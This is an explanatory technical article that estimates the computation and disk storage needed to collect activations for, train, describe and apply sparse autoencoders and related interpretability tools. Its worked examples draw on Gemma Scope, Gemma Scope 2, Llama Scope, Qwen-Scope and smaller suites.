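# Compute and storage costs of interpretability tools for large language models

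## What are these tools, and which steps cost computation or storage?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts until the network predicts text well. Nobody chooses what any one parameter is for, so researchers build tools to work out what the parts of the finished model do. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that breaks the internal signals of the model under study (the subject model) into pieces that a person can often name.

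These tools are also made with machine learning, and they require computation and storage of their own. *Gemma Scope* (2024) announces several hundred sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind made for its Gemma 2 language models. It reports that making them took about 15% of the computation used to train the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, plus about 20 pebibytes of disk space (a pebibyte is roughly 1.1 million gigabytes). Understanding where these figures come from requires some knowledge of how a language model works.

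### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 22.9 billion tokens in 16.2 billion words of web text, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The model predicts each token from the ones before it.

Most language models share a design, the transformer, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe in a form that suits interpretability. The model turns each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, sends the vector through a stack of layers, and converts what emerges into a prediction. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector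 it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so that after any layer

new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output.

An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one point in this process. In the residual stream, it has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A site is a place in a layer where researchers collect activations. The three usual sites are the attention output, the MLP output and the updated residual stream, which all appear in the sum above. In *Gemma Scope*, the technical report behind the DeepMind release, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) collected activations at all three sites in every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. The nine-billion-parameter model has 42 layers, and therefore 126 sites.

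### Why single neurons were hard to read

Each MLP contains neurons, units that each compute a single number per token. One neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, so interpreting a model takes more than labelling its neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

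A likely reason is superposition, the storing of more concepts than a vector has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in a tiny network trained to compress five made-up features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, the network stored more than two, in directions that partly overlapped. The overlap causes interference only when two features occur together, which seldom happens with rare features. The researchers were unsure how far the result applies to real models.

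If it does carry over, the meaningful units are directions in the space of activations, there are more of them than there are neurons, and only a few are in use on any one token. *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) both took up the same tool for finding them. (Whether neurons are really such poor units is again in dispute, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, got good results from neurons alone.)

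### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x and performs two operations:

f = σ(E x + b)  (the encoder)

x̂ = D f + c  (the decoder)

E and D are tables of learned numbers, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative or small entries to zero. The vector f has many more entries than x. Each entry is a latent, and the number of latents is the autoencoder's width. Each latent has its own column of D, which is a direction in the space of activations. The decoder rebuilds x by adding up these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its latent. Many papers call latents "features". Lieberum and colleagues distinguished the two terms because a direction the autoencoder has learned need not be a concept the subject model uses.

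Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents that are not zero)

The left term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right term is the sparsity penalty, and the constant λ sets its weight. The 2023 work penalised the sum of the latents' strengths instead of their number, and *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for these tools, presents that version as standard. The encoder and decoder have changed less, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the same two equations for them.

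Google DeepMind explains sparsity with omelettes: a model writing about them will have eggs in play but probably not relativity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word in a French omelette recipe gives the activation x = (10, 11, 5, −3), and that the autoencoder has eight latents. Five of them, relativity included, are at zero. The other three are active:

| Latent | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
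|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 10 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (6, 8, 0, 0) |
| Eggs | 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 3, 4, 0) |
| Instructions | 5 | (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6) | (4, 0, 0, −3) |
| Sum | | | (10, 11, 4, −3) |

The copy is off by 1 in the third number, so the reconstruction error is 1. With λ = 2 and three active latents, the loss is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. Using a fourth latent to remove the error would raise the loss to 0 + 2 × 4 = 8, so training leaves the error in place. With λ = 0.5, the fourth latent would lower the loss from 2.5 to 2. In this way, λ controls the sparsity level, the average number of latents active on a token.

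Nobody knows the right width or sparsity level beforehand, so developers train autoencoders with several of each. The Gemma Scope autoencoders range from about 16,000 latents to about a million. A set of autoencoders that covers many layers and sites of one subject model is called a suite. The Gemma Scope suite has more than 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately.

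Several other tools work on the same activations. A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) tested transcoders on small models. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property chosen in advance. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the report on DeepMind's successor suite, still describes autoencoder suites as costly compared with linear probes. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced this tool.

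### Two rules for counting computation

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two rules of thumb cover most of what follows:

- Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.
- Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

The 2 comes from matrix multiplication, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training includes that forward run and adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change. For every matrix, the backward pass needs two more products of the same size, one to get the correction to the matrix and one to pass the error signal to the layer below, so it adds 4 FLOP per parameter to the forward run's 2. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the derivation.

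The rules leave out the computation used to compare tokens with one another in attention, which exceeds the rest only in very long texts (beyond about 64,000 tokens for a model whose residual stream has 8,000 numbers). In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, only those parameters count. Sparse autoencoders take slightly less computation to train than the rules predict. The research institute Epoch AI points out that the backward pass through a network's bottom layer takes 2 FLOP per parameter instead of 4, because no layer below it needs an error signal. The encoder is the autoencoder's bottom layer and has half its parameters, so the average for training is about 5 FLOP per parameter, though 6 is close enough for estimates.

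### The five steps that cost something

Using a sparse autoencoder involves collecting activations, storing them, training the autoencoder, describing its latents and applying it to new text. These steps need different amounts of computation and storage. In a round-number example, the subject model has 10 billion parameters and 126 places to collect activations. Each activation has 4,000 numbers, and each place has its own autoencoder with 100,000 latents.

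Collecting means running the subject model over a large body of text and copying out its activations. By the first rule, this takes 20 billion FLOP per token. One run yields the activations at all 126 places, so collecting from more of them adds almost no computation.

Storage grows with each place in the model where activations are collected. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used takes up about 4 bytes per token. An activation of 4,000 numbers, stored at the 4 bytes per number that Lieberum and colleagues chose, takes 16,000 bytes, so 126 activations for a single token take about 2 megabytes. A developer can avoid storing them by running the subject model again for every training job, but this repeats the computation needed to collect them. Reading stored activations can also slow training. An autoencoder is so shallow that a chip processes a batch of activations in a fraction of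 a second, and slow disks leave the chip idle until the next batch arrives.

Training one autoencoder takes less compute than running the subject model. Its encoder and decoder each have 4,000 × 100,000 parameters, or 800 million in total, so by the second rule training needs 4.8 billion FLOP per token, about a quarter of the compute used for collection. Training all 126 autoencoders needs about 600 billion FLOP per token, thirty times the compute used for collection. Training therefore accounts for much of the difference in compute between a single autoencoder and a suite.

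Training does not label the latents. Finding out what a latent responds to requires reading the passages where it is active, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) considered infeasible for people to do for millions of latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, they had language models write and score the descriptions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports a price of $0.006 per latent for a small model to draft a description and revise it over four rounds, and estimates less than $0.13 per latent with frontier models. At those prices, describing the 12.6 million latents in the example suite would cost roughly $76,000 to $1.6 million.

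Applying the autoencoder to new text is an ongoing step. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026), for instance, uses latents to monitor the topic of a text while the model is generating it, and such a monitor has to run on every token for as long as the service is up. The added computation per token is small because detection needs only the encoder. In the example, the encoder adds 0.8 billion FLOP to the subject model's 20 billion, or 4%, for each place monitored.

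Real projects can be very different from the example. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) describes a medical model that handles images and text, with autoencoders at ten of its layers and steering at four of those. The pipeline took about 27 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one chip), and training the autoencoders took less than one GPU-hour of that. The rest went into collecting activations and finding which latents had a causal effect on the output. In use, steering added less than 5% to the running time.

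### What to compare a cost with

Google DeepMind described the compute used for Gemma Scope in two ways. The announcement puts it at about 15% of the training compute of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the technical report puts it at over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Both figures describe the same computation, but it seems larger when compared with GPT-3, a former frontier model, than with a small model like Gemma 2 9B.

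For a company that has just paid to train a model, the natural measure is a share of the training compute, because it shows how much studying the model would add to that spending. This measure is less useful to a university group that downloaded the model for free. The relevant figure for them is money, which also puts disks, chips and paid calls to a language model on one scale, though prices date quickly. Chip-hours date more slowly, but they aren't directly comparable across different kinds of chip.

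Calendar time can vary independently of all of these. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 7.91 hours on a single Nvidia A800 chip to train one autoencoder on a one-billion-parameter model, with nine candidate layers. At that rate, training a separate autoencoder for each of the nine layers would take about three days on one chip or eight hours on nine chips, for the same number of chip-hours. The difference matters when a release date is close. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in the pre-deployment audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and a tool for that purpose has to be ready before the audit ends.

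## How much computation does it take to train sparse autoencoders?

Training one sparse autoencoder takes far less compute than training the language model it describes. A wide one for Gemma 2 9B takes about 0.01% of the compute that Google used to train the model. Gemma Scope took 15% of that amount because DeepMind trained more than two thousand sparse autoencoders, at different places in the Gemma 2 models and with different settings.

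### The cost of one autoencoder

Two numbers set the size of a sparse autoencoder: the length of the activation it reads, d, and its width, M. The encoder and the decoder have dM parameters each, or 2dM together. (The offsets add only a few numbers per latent, against thousands in the tables.) At 6 FLOP per parameter per token,

training compute = 6 × 2dM × tokens = 12dM × tokens

The formula does not include the sparsity level because ordinary matrix multiplication uses as much compute on a zero as on any other number. An autoencoder with 10 active latents therefore takes as much compute to train as one with 100.

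In Gemma 2 9B, an activation from the residual stream has 3,584 numbers. Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on these activations, using 8 billion tokens of text for each. One of them therefore took

12 × 3,584 × 131,072 ≈ 5.6 × 10⁹ FLOP per token

5.6 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁹ tokens ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Google trained Gemma 2 9B, which has 9.2 billion parameters, on 8 trillion tokens. This took approximately 6 × 9.2 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹² ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the autoencoder took about 0.01% as much computation, because it has a tenth as many parameters as the model and was trained on a thousandth as much text.

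Collecting the activations by running the model over 8 billion tokens takes 2 × 9.2 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, three times the compute for training the autoencoder. Collecting them from an early layer takes less, because the run can stop there. Together, the two steps take less than 0.05% of the compute for pretraining.

Lieberum and colleagues also timed the training. A batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which they put at 50.8% of the chips' peak speed. The formula gives 23 trillion FLOP for the batch, or 513 trillion per second. Google rates a TPUv3 at 123 trillion FLOP per second, so eight of them peak at 984 trillion, and the formula implies a utilisation of 52%. This close match mainly confirms that DeepMind counted compute in the same way. It is not an independent test, because DeepMind's utilisation figure is itself calculated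 from a FLOP count. A stricter count, allowing for the fact that the backward pass through the encoder needs less compute, would have given a utilisation of 43%.

The measured 45 milliseconds per batch gives the running time directly. Eight billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches, which take 24 hours. One Nvidia H100 has about the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as those eight older chips, so the same job would take roughly 25 H100-hours if the H100 ran at the same fraction of its peak speed.

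### How wide, and on how much text?

The subject model determines d, the length of its activation vectors, and the developer chooses the autoencoder's width (its number of latents) and the number of training tokens. Lieberum and colleagues trained their autoencoders with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. The widest autoencoders have 64 times as many latents as the narrowest and train on 4 times as many tokens, so they take 256 times as much compute. For Gemma 2 9B, training a million-latent autoencoder takes 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.16% of the compute used to pretrain the model.

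More recent work shows what the extra width and text buy. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained autoencoders on one middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, a model from Meta, with an average of 32 latents active on a token. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the copies reproduce (1 would be a perfect copy). These are the best scores they got at each width and training length:

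| Width | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.653 |
| 32K | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.681 |
| 64K | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.703 |
| 128K | 0.673 | 0.711 | 0.720 |

The narrowest autoencoder gained almost nothing from the last doubling of text, while the widest was still improving. Three cells in the table need similar amounts of training compute, about 10¹⁸ FLOP by the formula. The 16K autoencoder on 1.28 billion tokens reached 0.653, the 32K one on 640 million tokens reached 0.680, and the 128K one on 128 million tokens, which needs slightly less compute than the others, reached 0.673. With this much compute, a moderate width and a moderate amount of text did better than a narrow autoencoder with more text or a wide one with less. Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting only once, so differences of a thousandth or two may be noise.

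By this measure, DeepMind's 4 billion tokens seem more than enough for a 16,384-latent autoencoder, but the extra tokens may help it learn rare concepts. An autoencoder can only learn concepts that appear in its training text. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens will appear about 64 times in 640 million tokens and 400 times in 4 billion. Explained variance would barely change if the autoencoder learned this concept, because the concept is absent from nearly all the activations used to calculate the score. Such concepts may be the ones that matter to someone looking for rare and dangerous behaviour.

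### Why Gemma Scope took so much more

A suite multiplies the cost of one autoencoder by four numbers:

training runs = layers × sites × widths × sparsity levels

DeepMind trained sparse autoencoders on 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, at 3 sites in each layer and with 2 widths at each site. If it trained each width at five sparsity levels, that would be 42 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,260 training runs for one language model.

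Earlier projects on models of this size had mostly trained autoencoders on the residual stream at a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to cover every layer because they thought this was essential for circuit analysis, which traces how a computation passes from one part of a model to the next and so needs a readable version of each part along the way. They used a range of sparsity levels because nobody knows the best one beforehand.

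Gemma Scope came out in July 2024 with over 30 million latents in its main release. Most of the autoencoders are for Gemma 2 9B and its smaller relative Gemma 2 2B. A few cover three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model and three layers of the chat version of the 9B model. Applying 12dM to the published list of widths, layers and token counts shows where the compute went. The figures below are for one sparsity level and leave out a small set of transcoders:

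| Part of Gemma Scope | Autoencoders | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, every layer and site, 131K latents | 126 | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 50% |
| 2B and 9B, three layers each, 1M latents | 6 | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 30% |
| 2B, every layer and site, 65K latents | 78 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9% |
| 2B and 9B, every layer and site, 16K latents | 204 | 0.5 × 10²¹ | 4% |
| Other widths, 27B and chat models | 17 | 0.8 × 10²¹ | 7% |
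| Total | 431 | 1.2 × 10²² | 100% |

Six autoencoders with a million latents each used 30% of the training compute, while 204 narrow ones used 4%. Covering every layer and site therefore takes little compute if the autoencoders are narrow, but a lot if they are wide.

Dividing the more than 2,000 released autoencoders by 431 gives nearly five sparsity levels for each. Multiplying 1.2 × 10²² FLOP by five gives 6 × 10²² FLOP.

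Both of the comparisons that Lieberum and colleagues published agree with this estimate. Taking 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B gives

0.15 × 4.4 × 10²³ ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

Taking 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens, gives

0.20 × 6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.3 × 10²² FLOP

Google trained Gemma 2 9B partly by distillation, in which a larger model's predictions serve as the training target. The 15% figure would be lower if Gemma 2 9B's training compute included the compute used to produce those predictions.

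The released autoencoders account for about 6 × 10²² FLOP, nearly all of the published totals. Collecting the activations took about 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2% of the total, because all the autoencoders for a model can share them. The remainder would not cover many failed or exploratory runs, so either DeepMind had few of these or, more probably, the totals include only the final training runs. At the efficiency DeepMind measured, 6 × 10²² FLOP would take one H100 about 33,000 hours.

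### Gemma Scope 2

The successor suite covers Gemma 3, a newer model family, in all five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders on every layer of each model, with the autoencoders at the same three sites as before. These all-layer tools come in two widths (16K and 256K latents) and two sparsity levels (about 10 and about 100 active latents). Four layers of each model, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through, have tools in more widths (up to a million latents for the residual stream) and three sparsity levels.

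The transcoders come in two versions, one of which adds a learned matrix that maps the input directly to the output. This matrix handles the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the latents only need to represent the rest. The suite also has tools that span several layers, which take considerably more compute to train than single-layer ones.

Together the five models have 188 layers, so the base models have 188 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 2,256 all-layer autoencoders and 188 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,504 all-layer transcoders. Every tool also has a counterpart for the chat version of its model, which brings the total to about 7,500, not counting the four-layer sets. To make the chat versions, McDougall and colleagues continued training the base models' autoencoders on conversations, with user prompts from public datasets and replies written by Gemma. This converges faster than training from scratch.

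No one has published the total compute used to train Gemma Scope 2 or the number of training tokens. In the announcement, McDougall and colleagues reported over 1 trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data. The parameter count looks conservative, because the 2dM rule gives about 3.3 trillion parameters for the 256K-latent autoencoders and transcoders on every layer of the base models if each sparsity level and each version counts separately. DeepMind may have counted each autoencoder once, regardless of its number of sparsity levels, which gives close to 1 trillion.

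A rough compute estimate is possible if the wide tools got 8 billion tokens each, as most of the wide autoencoders in the original suite did. The disk space is compatible with that, since activations from 8 billion tokens at all these places would fill about 80 of the 110 petabytes at 4 bytes per number. Then

6 × 3.3 × 10¹² parameters × 8 × 10⁹ tokens ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

That estimate, which excludes the chat versions, the four-layer sets and the multi-layer tools, is about two and a half times the total for Gemma Scope. It is about 7% of the compute used to pretrain Gemma 3 27B, the largest model studied, on 14 trillion tokens. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it depends directly on the assumed number of tokens.

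Most users need only part of the suite. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for the tools on one of the chat models, recommends the four-layer sets for anything short of full circuit analysis, with a width of 64K or 256K and medium sparsity. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the all-layer tools have about five times as many parameters as the four-layer sets, so much of the compute and storage the suite requires is for circuit tracing.

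### Other open suites

Other developers have released suites for Llama and Qwen models, and they kept costs down by cutting different terms of the multiplication.

For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 tools on Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the model's 32 layers has autoencoders at the three usual sites and a transcoder, all in two widths and at a single sparsity level. During training, the autoencoders keep the 50 strongest latents on each token and set the others to zero, so the developer can choose the sparsity level directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. The team trained only on the base model, then tested the residual-stream autoencoders on the chat version. They worked about as well there at every layer except the last, which is some evidence that a second suite for the chat model would have been unnecessary.

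For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained 544 autoencoders on seven models with between 1.7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using only residual-stream activations. The autoencoders come in 14 groups, each with one autoencoder for every layer of a model, and most models have groups at more than one sparsity level. The compute needed to train one autoencoder depends little on the subject model's parameter count. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of two mixture-of-experts models in the set, has twenty times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, but both have residual-stream activations of 2,048 numbers. An autoencoder with 32K latents therefore takes the same training compute per token for either model. Collecting the activations takes only slightly more compute for the larger model, because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters on each token.

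A much smaller community release, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, has one autoencoder for each of the 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each was trained on only 110 million tokens, all from the coding domain. The suite was intended for choosing features to help train a draft model for code, so it did not need to describe the Qwen model in general. By the formula, training all 64 autoencoders took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half of what DeepMind used for a single 131K-latent autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B.

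In a university project at the lower end of the scale, Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders to find out whether the ones with more readable latents are also better for steering a model (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). They trained one for each combination of five autoencoder designs, six sparsity levels and three models, using one middle layer of each model.

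Token counts are missing for several of these projects, so total training compute is not available for all of them, but the formula still lets us compare their training compute per token. The second column from the right gives this figure for each project, which is the sum of 12dM over all its tools.

| Project | Subject models | Tools | Widths | Tokens per tool | FLOP per token, all tools | Total FLOP |
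|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Over 2,000 | 16K to 1M | 4 to 16 billion | 7 × 10¹² | 6 × 10²² |
| Llama Scope, He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 32K, 128K | Not published | 1.0 × 10¹² | Not published |
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Over 7,000 | 16K to 1M | Not published | 2 × 10¹³ (all-layer tools, base models) | Not published |
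| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 544 | 32K to 128K | Not published | 1.5 × 10¹² | Not published |
| *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* | Qwen3.8-27B | 64 | 40,960 | 110 million | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ (by formula) |
| University project, Wang and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Qwen 2.5 3B | 90 | 16K | About 500 million | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ (by formula) |

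Even if each tool were trained on 8 billion tokens, Llama Scope would take only about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP and the Qwen team's suite about 1.2 × 10²², roughly a seventh and a fifth of Gemma Scope's compute. DeepMind's 15% is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a suite needs. It reflects a decision to combine wide autoencoders, three sites, about five sparsity levels and billions of tokens. The project with 64 autoencoders also covers every layer of its model, which is three times the size of Gemma 2 9B, with less than a three-thousandth of the compute. However, its autoencoders are much narrower in scope and shouldn't be expected to describe how the model handles poetry or medical advice.

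### What small projects spend in practice

Small projects use many more chip-hours than the formula alone would suggest. Wang and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders on each of three models using two Nvidia A800 chips, which took 17 hours for Gemma 2 2B, 37 hours for Qwen 2.5 3B and 60 hours for Gemma 2 9B. With both chips running throughout, that is 228 GPU-hours, or about two and a half per autoencoder. The chips could in principle have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic in that time. Training the autoencoders accounts for only 9% of this, compared with the roughly 50% that DeepMind reached with a wide autoencoder.

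Some of the gap probably comes from running the subject models, which the 12dM formula leaves out. The training times suggest this, because the autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B took 3.5 times as long as those for Gemma 2 2B. That is close to the ratio of the two models' parameter counts (about 3.5), whereas the larger model's activations are only 1.6 times as long. Qwen 2.5 3B is an exception, since its autoencoders took longer than the model's size would predict. He et al. also found that generating activations was slower than training on them. Narrow autoencoders are also harder to run efficiently. Lieberum et al. found that when autoencoders are small enough, moving the data onto the chip takes longer than the training step itself.

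Software and hardware set-up can affect the GPU-hours needed for training as much as the size of the job does. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes two autoencoders, each with 64 latents for every number in the activation and each trained on the same 80 gigabytes of text. The one for Qwen3-1.7B took 116 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. The one for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 352, although it should have needed only a little over half as much compute because that model's activations are shorter. The slower run used eight chips rather than four, and may have used them less efficiently. A single figure in GPU-hours may therefore be a poor guide to how much computation an autoencoder requires.

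Training a sparse autoencoder for a quick experiment can take minutes. *Aligned Training* (2026), which tests a change to the training method on Gemma 2 2B and a 160-million-parameter model, reports about 13 minutes on one H100 to train an autoencoder on 50 million tokens of text. A longer run of 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 H100-hours in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Either run needs only one chip, and a university group can repeat such runs many times.

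In projects of this kind, testing the autoencoders can take more compute than training them. Wang and colleagues ran six of the tests in SAEBench on their autoencoders, again with two A800 chips. The tests took about 54 minutes per autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, 72 minutes for Qwen 2.5 3B and 138 minutes for Gemma 2 9B. That adds up to 132 hours for all 90 autoencoders, compared with 114 hours for training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a study of the tests themselves, used about 84 H100-hours to train 16 autoencoders and between 500 and 650 to test them at many points during training. The whole project used an estimated two to three times as much compute as its listed experiments combined.

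## Why do stored activations fill petabytes, and is storing them worth it?

Anyone with the subject model and the original text can recompute a stored activation, and the text takes up thousands of times less space. DeepMind filled 20 pebibytes (PiB) with activations for Gemma Scope because it wanted to use each one many times and expected disks to cost less than rerunning the Gemma 2 models for every autoencoder.

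### From text to petabytes

The space needed is a simple product:

bytes stored = tokens × numbers per activation × bytes per number × sites × layers

At one site of Gemma 2 9B, a token's activation has 3,584 numbers of 4 bytes each and takes 14,336 bytes, against about 4 bytes for the token's text. For 8 billion tokens,

8 × 10⁹ × 14,336 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes = 115 terabytes, or about 100 tebibytes (TiB)

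The text for those tokens would fit on a 32-gigabyte memory stick, but the activations from three sites in each of 42 layers take up about 13 PiB. Gemma 2 2B, with 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers, adds about 5 PiB. The total is close to the 17 PiB that Lieberum and colleagues report for the two models.

The rest of the 20 PiB came from several smaller items. The million-latent autoencoders needed another 8 billion tokens at three layers of each model, and DeepMind also collected activations at three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Together these add about 0.9 PiB by the formula. Lieberum and colleagues also mention a generous buffer of spare tokens, and the chat model and the transcoders needed their own activations.

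The 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2 are roughly five times as much, and McDougall and colleagues gave no breakdown. The formula gives an idea of where the space went. Besides the three usual sites, the transcoders need the MLP's input, which makes four activations per layer. If DeepMind again stored 8 billion tokens at 4 bytes per number, the base models would have needed:

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Numbers per activation | Petabytes |
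|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 640 | 1.5 |
| 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4 |
| 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 11 |
| 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 24 |
| 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 43 |
| Total | 188 | | 83 |

The largest model accounts for half of the total. The remaining 27 petabytes could be activations from the chat models, for which McDougall and colleagues used a separate set of conversations. Every billion tokens of conversation would add about 10 petabytes, so two or three billion would account for the remainder. This is a guess, and a different token count for the base models would change it.

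The 110 petabytes that Gemma Scope 2's activations would take up is a modest amount for a large technology company. Meta (2026) reports running hundreds of storage clusters on the scale of an exabyte, which is about nine times as much. Smaller organisations can also store petabytes if they build the equipment themselves. Standard Intelligence's *How to Rack 30 Petabytes of Storage* describes a cluster that a small AI lab assembled in San Francisco from 2,400 mostly used hard drives, for $426,500 up front. The lab pays about $1 per terabyte per month, counting electricity, network fees and the up-front cost spread over three years, while Amazon's list price for bulk cloud storage is $21. Storing the activations for Gemma Scope would cost about $23,000 a month at the lab's rate and $470,000 a month at Amazon's. For Gemma Scope 2, it would cost about $110,000 or $2.3 million a month.

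Part of Amazon's price covers protection against data loss. Standard Intelligence went without this protection, reasoning that a training set can lose 5% of its data with little harm. Activations are even easier to replace, because the developer can recompute them.

### Is storing cheaper than regenerating?

Running Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes about three times as much compute as training one wide autoencoder on the resulting activations. A developer who needs the activations only once gains nothing by storing them, but DeepMind trained roughly 1,260 autoencoders on this model. One shared run took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, whereas running the model separately for each autoencoder, only up to the layer it needed, would have taken about 7 × 10²² FLOP, about as much as the entire suite took.

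The longer the activations are stored, the more disk rental reduces this saving. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general, although the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. They didn't publish the prices they used, but two examples give a rough test.

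The interpretability company Goodfire has collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines took six hours, or 480 GPU-hours, to process 3 billion tokens. The compressed activations take up 33 terabytes. Activations from one site of Gemma 2 9B take up 115 terabytes for 8 billion tokens, and one H100 running at half its peak speed would take about 83 hours to regenerate them.

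The table gives the chip-hour price at which regenerating activations costs exactly ten times as much as storing them. DeepMind's rule holds at any higher price.

| Storage, per terabyte per month | Kimi K2, 10 days | Kimi K2, 100 days | Gemma 2 9B, 10 days | Gemma 2 9B, 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own disks, $1 | $0.23 | $2.30 | $4.60 | $46 |
| Cloudflare list price, $15 | $3.40 | $34 | $69 | $690 |
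| Amazon list price, $21 | $4.80 | $48 | $97 | $970 |

If a chip costs $2.50 an hour, the rule holds for the Kimi activations on the company's own disks, but only barely at 100 days, and fails in every other case. Storing can still be worthwhile where the rule fails. Keeping the Kimi activations at Amazon for ten days would cost $230, while regenerating them would cost $1,200. After 100 days the storage bill would be $2,300, so deleting and regenerating them would have been cheaper.

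The Gemma columns probably make storage look less worthwhile than it is, because few developers collect activations at half of a chip's peak speed. Kimi K2 Thinking uses about 32 billion of its parameters on each token, so Goodfire's rate is about 11% of peak if the chips were H100s. At that efficiency, the thresholds for Gemma on owned disks fall to about $1 for 10 days and $10 for 100 days. So DeepMind's rule is plausible for a company that owns its disks and finishes within a few weeks, but it doesn't hold at cloud list prices for a model of this size.

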